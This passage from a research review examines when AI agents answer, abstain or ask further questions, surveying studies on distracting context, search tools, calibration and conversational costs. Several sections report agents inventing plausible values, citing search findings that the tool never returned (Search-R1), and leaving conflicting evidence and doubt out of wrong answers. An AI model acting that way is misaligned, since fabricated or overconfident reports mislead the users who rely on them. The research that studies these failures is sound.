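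Competing text did far more damage than neutral text. A model gives each token it has read a score, and the scores determine how much attention each token gets. If the evidence has score s* and the other tokens have scores sⱼ, the evidence's share of attention is

e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)).

Suppose the evidence is a single token with an attention score of 12, among 32,000 filler tokens with a score of 0. It gets 84% of the attention. Adding one more token with a score of 12 cuts the evidence's share to 46%.

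In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy stayed at 97% to 100% when the competing sentences gave codes only for other things. It fell to between 25% and 52% when at least one gave a different code for the river. But when a text gives conflicting codes for the same river, nothing in the text shows which one is right. A guess would be correct half the time with one rival code and a quarter of the time with three, so the low scores are weak evidence of poor reading. A careful agent would notice the conflict and ask which code applies.

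Other evidence also suggests that adding neutral text does little harm in simple tasks. In a test from *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models handled many short items in one prompt, and padding each item from about 136 to 326 tokens hardly changed performance.

Length may affect reasoning more than general knowledge. On general-knowledge questions, Liu's model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Du and colleagues chose blank space as the least distracting filler, but it was the most harmful in Liu's test. Du and colleagues' results with essays are more relevant to real documents. Liu didn't test visible text beyond 4,000 tokens on these questions.

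### How newer models cope

Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, tested more recent models on puzzles whose facts were scattered through book prose, with up to 32,000 tokens of text. Arjmandi removed three quarters of each text in two ways. One method kept every relevant fact and cut only filler, while the other cut the middle without checking what was there. The table shows the share of puzzles each model got right:

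| Model | Full text | Only filler removed | Middle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% | 30.8% |

Removing filler helped the two weaker models and made almost no difference to the stronger ones. Removing the middle hurt all four, because it left all the facts intact in fewer than 1% of cases. So for a strong model, a filter that drops a relevant fact is a bigger danger than the filler.

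*GraphNIAH* (2026) extends the comparison to much longer inputs. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. This drop was not statistically significant, but it would matter if real. The type of filler, such as essays, code or Wikipedia text, had no clear effect.

Extra text in the prompt may still make models less accurate on difficult problems. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), four models lost 9% to 15% of their accuracy on olympiad-style mathematics when the prompt also contained a long irrelevant text or other tasks. Models also wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens for the same problems. If a model reasons less when it has more to read, it might also settle on a diagnosis sooner, which would fit the short consultations of the Long Context baseline. The mathematics problems don't test this, though, because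 they don't involve deciding whether to ask a patient another question.

The content of the extra text matters too. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) builds on earlier work which found that related but unhelpful passages made answers worse, while random ones did not. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that removing the related but unhelpful passages helps substantially only when almost none remain. It also attributes most of the gain from ordinary filtering to the shorter input, which is hard to reconcile with Liu's claim that added length does little harm.

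### When the text looks complete

Most of these tests measure whether a model finds an answer that is present. An agent that may decline also has to detect when the answer is missing, and documents on the right topic can make this harder. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four models received legal questions with passages that didn't contain the answer. They declined 95.0% of the time when the passages were random, but less often when the passages were on a similar topic. Across all the unanswerable sets, they declined 81.9% of the time.

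Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *ClinTraceBench*, studied the same problem in patient histories. They turned the hospital records of 385 patients into dialogues covering several visits and wrote 6,271 questions about them. Of these, 1,500 asked for facts that the record didn't contain. The models were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they received the history in different forms. The table gives approximate averages over the four:

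| What the model received | Abstained when the fact was missing | Lab values right | Treatment facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 31% | 0% | 18% |
| Last visit only | 92% | 14% | 29% |
| Full record | 76% | 81% | 93% |
| Five retrieved visits | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Timeline in table form | 54% | 91% | 62% |
| Summary of 500 tokens | 82% | 36% | 45% |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 83% | 51% | 64% |

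The models abstained on 88% to 99% of the questions about missing facts when they had only the last visit, but on 70% to 91% when they had the full record. The earlier visits didn't contain the answers either, but including them made every model more likely to answer. In more than half of the genuine errors with the full record, the model made up a plausible value.

Some of the gap comes from scoring, because the strict count missed some wordy refusals. Under a more lenient count, abstention was 83.8% with the full record and 93.0% with the last visit.

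A bigger limitation is that every question in this task was unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score 100% and the task can't detect over-abstention. The last visit rarely contains the lab value needed to answer a question, so a model given only that visit has good reason to decline most questions. Its high score on the abstention task could therefore reflect a general reluctance to answer.

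In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 1,000 questions about patient histories that averaged about 35,000 tokens. In 286 of the questions, the record didn't support the premise, and the right response was to say so or decline to answer. The models' average accuracy on these questions was 14.8% with the full history and 28.7% to 33.5% with retrieved passages, extracted facts or both.

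That comparison exaggerates the harm of a full history, because Mistral 7B produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it received one, and the researchers counted failures as wrong. Without Mistral, the averages are:

| What the model received | Unsupported premise | Answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 14.0% | 57.4% |
| Retrieved passages | 22.0% | 60.0% |
| Extracted facts | 23.9% | 47.7% |
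| Passages and facts | 25.4% | 61.8% |

Retrieved passages still led to better results than the full history on both kinds of question, so the improvement on unsupported premises doesn't seem to be just reluctance to answer. Extracted facts alone improved results on one kind but worsened them on the other. However, all the rates for unsupported premises are low, and larger models might do much better.

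### Choosing what the model reads

Models find facts almost as well from retrieved passages as from the full record. In ClinTraceBench, Wang and colleagues retrieved whole visits, and the right visit was among the top five for 92.6% of the questions they could check. With retrieval, scores on lab values and treatments were only a few points lower than with the full record, and abstention was slightly higher. Retrieval works less well when the answer depends on many visits, such as a trend in a patient's kidney function, although the models also did badly on trends with the full record.

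The timeline was best for lab values and worst for abstention. A tidy table may look complete even when the requested value is missing.

With summaries, the models abstained more often than with the full record but lost more than half of the lab values. To find out what else disappears, the researchers edited some dialogues before creating the summaries and the stores of extracted facts, adding a sentence in which a physician linked a finding to a diagnosis. The models recovered none of 19 such links from the summaries and at most one from either of two memory systems, although the lab result itself usually survived. In the pancreatitis case, a summary might keep the HIV tablets and the abdominal pain but lose a doctor's note connecting them.

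A graph keeps such links explicit, but following them can bring in too much text. In *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared search methods on 378 documents about particle detectors. Combining keyword search with search by meaning put the exact supporting passage in the top five results for 91.7% of 48 answerable questions. Graph expansion, which adds passages about related concepts, did so for 35.4%, though it found the right paper much more often.

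The test also included 12 questions that the documents couldn't answer, and the model declined all of them when it used the combined search. Graph expansion brought in plausible passages that didn't support an answer, which weakened the signal to abstain. But the sample is small, and a model that wrongly answered a fifth of such questions would still decline all 12 about 7% of the time.

KnowGuard uses a similar expansion step, yet adding graph triplets raised its accuracy by about six points on two of the three datasets. This may be because KnowGuard can use a related fact to generate a question for the patient. The same fact can mislead the model when it judges whether it has enough evidence to answer, though KnowGuard's ranking may reduce that risk.

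Staged reading separates finding the evidence from using it. In Du and colleagues' version, the model first copies out the relevant parts of a long text, then answers in a fresh prompt containing only those parts and the question. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. About 6 points of that gain may be unrelated to length, since the method also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without any filler. GPT-4o, a stronger model, gained at most 4 points on a test with longer documents.

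The method depends on the first stage keeping the relevant text. If the model leaves out the sentence about NRTIs, the second stage has to work without it, and the agent might decline to answer or ask the patient about something the guideline already covers. Du and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate retrieval, and they measured only whether answers were right. An agent could catch omissions by rereading the full document before it declines, though this adds another search step.

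### Overload for the user

Users can also get too much information. Compensis (2026), in *Information Overload in Information Seeking with Conversational Agents*, surveyed 50 people in Germany about their experience with chatbots. They rated their overload at 3.74 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint. People who found responses too detailed reported more overload, with a correlation of 0.44. The correlation for irrelevant details was similar, at 0.41, but only the amount of detail remained a significant predictor when Compensis analysed the two together.

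The survey is small and relies on people's own reports, so it can't establish that long responses caused the overload. Shorter isn't always better, since 16 of the 45 people with usable answers to that question had also received responses that were too short. To cope with complex responses, 29 of the 45 asked follow-up questions and 25 had the answer shortened, so an agent that shows a patient everything it found could add turns to the consultation. Participants were fairly positive about automatic summaries, rating them 4.96. An investigating agent could leave out the guideline text, ask the patient one short question and provide the sources on request.

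## Does searching make a model less willing to decline?

Searching makes most models less willing to decline, but only slightly. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same questions with and without a search tool. With search, the models answered more questions correctly but abstained less often when a question had no answer. One small model accounts for most of the average drop in abstention.

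### The same questions with and without search

The benchmark, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some are about things nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"). Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out a detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Xie and colleagues matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar subject and length. The models could search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times, and each search returned three short passages. As in AbstentionBench, a request for clarification counted as abstention.

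On average, the share of answerable questions the models got right rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The figures for each model are more informative:

| Model | Right answers, no search | With search | Abstention, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 57.5% | 71.7% | 53.5% | 47.6% |
| o4-mini | 62.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% | 49.2% |
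| Kimi K2 | 62.2% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 60.7% | 72.1% | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 62.2% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% | 54.2% | 60.8% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.3% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 71.3% | 52.0% | 48.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56.1% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 53.2% |

Hermes3-3B's abstention score fell 33.3 points, and the other eight models' scores fell about 2.5 points on average. A change of two or three points in one model could be chance, but seven of the eight moved in the same direction. The published average without search seems slightly too high. The nine models' scores without search average 53.6%, which makes the overall fall about 6 points instead of 7.

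Those eight models also gained 12.6 points in correct answers. If correct answers and correct abstentions count equally, search would lower their total score only when more than about 84% of the questions were unanswerable. That threshold would be lower if answering an unanswerable question did more harm than missing an answerable one.

The effect of searching also depended on the kind of question. With search, the eight models' abstention rate fell from 67.8% to 64.1% on questions with false premises and from 27.1% to 23.2% on questions with a missing detail. It hardly changed on questions about things nobody knows (63.1% without search and 63.5% with it).

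Search can hide the fact that a question is missing a detail. In one of the examples, Llama 3.2 3B was asked "Who was playing when the shooting started?" and first replied that it needed to know which shooting the user meant. With search, it found a report of a 2004 shooting at a nightclub in Ohio and named the band on stage. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a question referred to "we" without specifying the country. A search brought up the criteria for adopting the euro, which made the question's subject seem clear. In both cases only the user could supply the missing fact, so the agent should have asked.

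### The cost of more searches

Xie and colleagues use "over-searching" for searches that no longer improve the result. To measure the cost, they introduce tokens per correctness (TPC), which divides the total cost of all responses by the number of correct ones. A right abstention counts as correct. The cost of one response is

tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × number of searches.

The weights reflect typical prices for models and search services. Suppose a model answers ten questions, reading 100 tokens and writing 200 for each, and gets six right. Each answer costs 225, so TPC is 2,250 / 6 = 375. If the model also searches once per question and reads 500 more tokens each time, each answer costs 850. If it then gets seven right, TPC is 8,500 / 7 = 1,214. The one additional correct answer cost 8,500 − 2,250 = 6,250, which TPC doesn't show because it is an average.

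Across the nine models, search doubled average TPC from 382 to 765. This alone doesn't show that the searches were wasteful, because even a useful search adds at least 500 to the cost. A better test is whether further searches still help. Xie and colleagues varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, this time using its own search tool:

| Searches allowed | Correct overall | TPC |
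|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Abstention fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with up to 19 searches. Allowing more than three searches roughly doubled the cost without improving the overall result. For most models, the most expensive responses were answers to unanswerable questions, often given after repeated searches.

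In another test, the researchers cut each successful search sequence short to find the fewest searches that gave the same result. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. But this measure counts a search as waste if it only confirms an answer the model already had, even though such checks can be reasonable, as when a doctor checks a correct diagnosis against a guideline.

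### Poor sources and earlier questions

When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisier collection of general web pages, average TPC for six models rose from 733 to 2,607, but abstention stayed at about 50%. Live web search lowered abstention to 46.5% and raised right answers slightly, from 71.4% to 72.3%. The collected pages may have been so clearly unhelpful that the models still abstained, whereas live search more often returns something that looks like an answer.

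GPT-4o mini abstained less as a conversation grew longer if the earlier questions were all answerable or a mix of answerable and unanswerable. If they were all unanswerable, it abstained about as often or slightly more. An agent that has just answered several routine questions may therefore be more likely to answer an unanswerable one, though the researchers tested this with only one model.

### Passages that say there is no answer

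Some passages state that nobody knows the answer or that the question is flawed. Xie and colleagues call these negative evidence and group the unanswerable questions by how much of it the models found:

| Passages found | Abstention, range over six models |
|---|---|
| No negative evidence | 16–20% |
| Some, but no more than half | 36–57% |
| More than half | 72–84% |
| Only negative evidence | 89–99% |

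Such passages made up only 13% to 22% of what five of the models retrieved for unanswerable questions, presumably because people write more about what they know than about what they don't.

The table doesn't prove that these passages cause abstention. Negative evidence is easiest to find for famous mysteries such as the location of Atlantis, and models may already have learned that those have no answer. To test the effect directly, the researchers wrote ten passages for each question, explaining why the information was unavailable, and added them to the documents. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because many of the new passages ranked too low to reach the models.

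Telling the models that a question might be unanswerable changed abstention four times as much as search did in the typical model. It raised abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered correct answers from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples raised abstention further, to 63.4%, but one example asked who would be US president in 2050, which closely resembles some of the test questions. The models could therefore recognise more of the unanswerable questions than their ordinary behaviour suggests.

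### Search raises confidence, while running code lowers it

Search may also make a model surer of its mistakes. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. One had no tool, one had a prompt telling it to use a tool, and one had additional training in using the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs, for mathematics. The table shows average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong:

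| Test | Tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns passages, and the model may take finding something as a sign that its answer is right.

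That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The search tests used factual questions and the code tests used mathematics, so the subject changed along with the tool. Training also matters, because the search version learned from a reward for exact answers, which gives no credit for admitting doubt. The prompted version avoids this problem, and it shows only about a third of the total rise on Natural Questions and about half on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles.

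Prompting the model to use code also lowered its accuracy, from 63.4% to 48.6% on MATH-500, so its lower confidence might reflect trouble writing programs. The trained version is better evidence that checking helps, because its accuracy rose to 77.0% while its confidence in wrong answers fell.

This small model's confidence was a poor guide with either tool. Even its lowest average with a tool, 0.868, would pass a threshold of 0.8. Its confidence also seems to barely respond to the quality of the search. On a set of short factual questions, the trained search version was right 34.8% of the time with a local copy of Wikipedia and 76.2% with live web search, with expected calibration errors of 0.610 and 0.213. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is the sum of its accuracy and calibration error, which is 0.96 with Wikipedia and 0.98 with web search. Larger models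 may behave differently, since the study covers only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

### A search tool that can report failure

If the lack of a failure signal is the problem, a search tool that reports failure should help. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested this with 557 questions whose answers were in Wikipedia. They removed the relevant passages from the search index, so the tool could return only passages without the answer. In a second condition, the tool instead returned a message that began "No reliable results were found for this query".

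The message had a large effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and on Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their average rate of declining rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Haiku, however, declined 80.3% of the HotpotQA questions but only 34.2% of those from Natural Questions.

When the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", the average for the three models rose to 92.5%. Putting a low-confidence warning above the usual passages raised it only to 29.2%, so the passages themselves seem to make the models more likely to answer.

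The message had little effect on two newer and stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which declined only 3.2% of the time after a failed search. They gave a correct answer from memory in 39% of cases and a wrong or hedged one in about 43%, although the scoring may count some right answers as wrong. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence worked better, but they still declined only 17.3% of the time.

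Answering from memory isn't always a mistake. The questions still had answers, and someone who wants to know a fact may welcome a correct answer from any source. But a lawyer who asks what a firm's contracts contain needs to know that the search found nothing. An agent could serve both by giving its remembered answer and saying clearly that the documents don't support it.

The behaviour of Search-R1, a model trained to search using a reward for exact answers, is harder to defend. It declined less than 1% of the time. In 72% of its wrong responses after failed searches, its reasoning included a supposed finding that the tool had never returned.

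These tests also assume that the tool always detects its own failures, which real tools do not. A simple predictor based on search scores detected only 16% of the failures on Natural Questions and 37% on HotpotQA. A language model that judged the passages detected 61% and 71%, but it also rejected the results for 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. With that judge, Qwen3-8B would decline a little over half of the unanswerable questions, but it would also fail to answer many questions it could have answered.

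### When are the passages enough?

To report failure, a tool needs a definition of it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

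Sufficiency differs from relevance, which Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* calls the wrong thing to measure. For the user who asked about redundancy pay, the clause requiring two years of service is highly relevant but not sufficient without the user's length of service. Sufficiency also differs from truth, since a passage that states a wrong answer can be sufficient.

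Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, could judge without seeing the right answer whether passages contained enough information to answer a question. It agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 cases. The researchers then used it to sort questions from standard tests. On one test, whose questions require combining several facts, it judged the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

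When the passages were insufficient to answer a question, leading models of the time often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. But they were right 35% to 62% of the time, partly because they could supply the missing information from memory. An agent that declined whenever its passages were insufficient would lose those correct answers.

Whether that loss is worth it depends on the stakes. Under the earlier threshold rule, a model that gets half of these questions right should decline if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

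Passages with part of the answer can be more tempting than passages with none of it. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four open models 709 research questions that they had answered wrongly from memory. The models received no passages, passages on the topic without the answer, partial evidence, or text that contained the answer. The table shows how often they abstained:

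| Model | No passages | On topic only | Partial evidence | Answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.0% | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 29.0% | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |

All four models abstained less with partial evidence than with passages that were merely on topic. Some of the additional answers may have been reasonable inferences, because partial evidence can point to the answer without stating it.

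Qwen3.5 and Gemma abstained far more often when given passages without the answer than when given no passages. This seems to conflict with the finding that search reduces abstention, but the comparison is uneven. The researchers chose only questions that a model had already answered wrongly from memory, so abstention without passages was bound to be low. Every prompt without passages also repeated the model's wrong answer, while a quarter of the prompts with passages left it out.

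### Recovering from an earlier mistake

Pagadala and colleagues included the earlier answers to see whether good evidence would correct them. When the conversation contained a confident wrong answer and the passages contained the right one, three of the four models stayed within about two points of their accuracy without the wrong answer. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%, and to 40.3% when the user insisted on the wrong answer.

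An earlier answer had more influence when the passages didn't settle the question. With passages that were merely on topic, adding the model's confident wrong answer lowered Gemma's abstention by 31.9 points. A user who insisted on a claim had the opposite effect on gpt-oss, raising abstention by 41.3 points. But the user's message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so some of these abstentions may have been refusals to do so.

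When Qwen3.5 and Nemotron searched for themselves, they opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of cases, even though the researchers had put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. In a separate comparison, showing 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of relevant documents found by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, well within the margin of error.

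Placing the decisive passage directly in the conversation, rather than an unhelpful one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Even then, in 19 of 51 cases Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned nothing. *HopRefusalBench* reports the same behaviour in Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which both used all eight searches on a question about a future Olympics and neither answered nor declined. A user who gets an empty response can't tell whether the question has no answer or the system has failed.

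### Conflicts that never reach the user

An agent can also find evidence against its answer and fail to mention it. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of a model and agent software on tasks where the model's memory or its sources conflicted with other evidence. They measured whether the agent noticed the conflict, took a further step to resolve it, and admitted any remaining uncertainty in its final answer.

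Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was good at recognising conflicts, with an F1 score of 90.0% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. But when it answered wrongly, it often didn't mention any doubt. Across agents and tests, the share of wrong answers in which agents admitted uncertainty fell from about 38% at low accuracy to under 10% at high accuracy. The conflicting answers usually first appeared in the first tenth of a task, so the agents generally had time to follow them up.

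A short addition to the prompt asked the agents to consider other readings of the evidence and report unresolved conflicts. On one set of research questions, GPT-5 then admitted uncertainty in 60.7% of its wrong answers, up from 1.6%, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

That improvement is hard to interpret because the measure covers only wrong answers. An agent that added "I may be mistaken" to every answer would score 100%, but its users couldn't tell which answers to check. A better test would also count how often the agent expressed doubt about its right answers.

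### Changing the names to test the evidence

*Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an answer follows from the supplied passages without asking the model how confident it is. If a user asks who runs Procter & Gamble and the passages describe only its products, the model may give a name from its training as if the passages supported it.

Twin Worlds replaces the names of people, organisations and places with invented ones, and shifts dates by a few years. It makes each replacement consistently in the question and the passages. The model answers the original and three altered versions, and the system translates the altered answers back. If a passage names the chief executive, the invented name should translate back to the real one. If no passage does, the model has no memories of the invented company to draw on, so its answer will probably change or disappear. The score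 is

agreeing versions / 3.

The system gives the original answer if the score is at least 0.6, which requires two of the three altered versions to agree with it, and otherwise abstains. One question was which position Gareth Bale played in his final season, but the passage said only that he had spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" for the original and one altered version but found no information in the other two, so the score was 0.33 and the system abstained.

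The researchers compared this with direct prompting and with a check based on Joren and colleagues' idea of sufficiency. The table shows abstention on two of the tests. Every question in FaithEval is unanswerable from its passages, while those in MIRAGE are answerable.

| Model | Test | Direct prompting | Sufficiency check | Twin Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | FaithEval | 5.1% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
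| GPT-5.1 | MIRAGE | 0.6% | 49.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | FaithEval | 24.7% | 58.3% | 64.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | MIRAGE | 1.0% | 14.4% | 0.9% |
| Mistral Small | FaithEval | 28.8% | 57.1% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Small | MIRAGE | 2.7% | 22.4% | 2.9% |

Twin Worlds declined most of the unanswerable questions but few of the answerable ones. If these results hold up, it avoids over-abstention much better than the sufficiency check does.

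There is some reason for doubt. In a separate comparison with human judges, Twin Worlds abstained in 14% of the cases where the judges considered the evidence sufficient, far more often than on MIRAGE. It also appears to raise GPT-5.1's accuracy on answerable HotpotQA questions from 93.2% to 93.9%, but Twin Worlds can only keep or withhold the original answer, so it can't produce more right answers. The gain must come from a different prompt or variation between runs, either of which may have affected the other comparisons too.

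Nguyen and colleagues also report that their method abstained on 71% of 200 difficult unanswerable questions, compared with 9% for agreement among repeated samples and 11% for the sufficiency check. However, they chose these questions because those two methods favoured answering them, which guaranteed that both would score low. A fairer comparison is with the best method not used to select the questions, which abstained on 31%.

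The method needs four model responses per question, and it works only when the names matter. As built, it wouldn't replace a drug or a symptom, so it couldn't properly test whether a guideline supports a link between NRTIs and pancreatitis. It also misses errors where the model misreads the passages the same way every time. On HotpotQA, GPT-5.1 still answered about 6% of the questions wrong.

### What would justify declining?

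A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would probably have found the answer. Let a be the probability, before the search, that the documents contain the answer, and let d be the chance that the agent finds the answer if it is there. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the answer is there is

a × (1 − d) / (a × (1 − d) + 1 − a).

If a is 0.7 and d is 0.9, the probability falls to 0.07 / 0.37 = 0.19, which is a reasonable basis for declining. If d is only 0.3, the probability falls to 0.49 / 0.79 = 0.62, and the agent has learned little. The lower value of d is realistic for hard questions. When Pagadala and colleagues let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search without help, the agents opened a decisive source in 8% to 32% of cases. Repeating a similar query won't help much, because it will probably miss the same page again.

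An agent can be more certain about a small, complete set of documents. To check whether a contract prohibits reverse engineering, it can read the whole contract and report that no such clause exists, though it may make reading errors if the contract is long. On the open web, it needs stronger evidence than a lack of results, such as a reliable source stating that nobody has located Atlantis or that tigers give birth to live young.

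Neither kind of search helps when the missing information is a fact about the case, such as which tablets a patient takes, so the agent should ask the patient. If the patient doesn't know and there is no record to check, the agent can decline to diagnose and give the missing medication history as the reason, so the patient or a doctor knows what to find out next.

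## When is another turn worth its cost?

An agent that could answer, decline or ask one more question needs to estimate what the question is worth. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision if the agent uses it correctly. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson as forerunners of the argument.

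### The value of free evidence

Suppose an agent has several possible actions. With no further evidence, it takes the action a with the highest expected value, EU(a). If it first observes a result e, it can take the best action for that result. Good's argument shows that

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a).

The left side is the value of the best action after each possible result, averaged over the results. The right side is the value of the best action now. The left side is at least as large because the agent could always ignore the result and take the action it would have taken anyway, which has the same average value as before. Choosing the best action for each result can only match or improve on that.

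Take the earlier payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which put the threshold for answering at 0.8. A doctor model with a 0.7 probability of being right should decline, because answering is worth −0.5. But suppose it can ask which tablets the patient takes, and the reply will move the probability to 0.95 or 0.45 with equal chance:

- At 0.95 it answers, which is worth 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.
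- At 0.45 it declines, which is worth 0.

The average is 0.375. The best choice without the question was worth 0, so the question is worth 0.375 before its cost. The agent should ask the question when the turn costs less than that.

A question has value only if the reply could change the decision. A question that moves the probability to 0.79 or 0.61 is worth nothing here on its own, because the agent would decline either way. It may still be worth asking as the first of two, but an agent that looks only one question ahead would never ask it. Suppose the first reply moves the probability to 0.78 or 0.62, and a second question can then move 0.78 to 0.90 or 0.66. The agent has a one in four chance of reaching 0.90, where answering is worth 0.5, so the plan is worth 0.125 before costs.

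### When a free search does harm

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. Wheeler describes the traditional reply that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. Dialogue agents violate two of the proof's conditions, because their turns have a cost and they may misread what they find.

Even a free search can do harm if the model misreads the result. Suppose the doctor model searches, finds nothing useful, and becomes more confident anyway, as the small model in the search experiments did on questions it got wrong. Its confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.9, so it answers, expecting the answer to be worth 0.5. The true probability is still 0.7, which makes the expected value −0.5. Without the search, the model would have declined and lost nothing.

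Searching can still help on average if it doesn't mislead the model in this way too often. If all the other searches are as useful as the question about tablets, searching breaks even when 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.5), or 43%, of searches are misleading.

### What a turn costs

Most obviously, another turn takes the user's time and patience. A patient can name their tablets in seconds, but a blood test requires a needle and perhaps a day. Some users will give up before the agent has finished asking. A search step spares the user this effort but still keeps them waiting.

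A late answer may be worth less even if the extra turns took nobody any effort. This delay can be included by multiplying the value of an answer by a discount factor for every turn. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a method for teaching models when to stop asking questions, defines its problem this way. With a factor of 0.9, a right answer initially worth 1 is worth 0.59 after five turns. This works when a wrong answer scores zero, as in *CaRT*. If a wrong answer carried a penalty of 4, the same discount would shrink the penalty to 1.39 after ten turns, which would treat a wrong diagnosis as less harmful because it came late. Subtracting a fixed penalty per turn avoids this problem.

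Computation grows faster than the number of turns, because the model processes the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 200 tokens, the model reads 3,000 tokens in total over five turns and 11,000 over ten, unless the system stores its earlier work.

The last cost is confusion. A longer conversation contains more facts, but they are scattered, and the model's own earlier guesses sit among them.

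### Getting lost in conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this last cost in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving school mathematics problems, and split each into pieces. In one example, a simulated user asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Over the next turns, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

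Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when an instruction was split over several turns than when the model received it all at once. Rewording the instruction to split it explains little of this drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the pieces together as a list. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction over just two turns was enough to lower scores.

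The models' reliability fell more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. The score of a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

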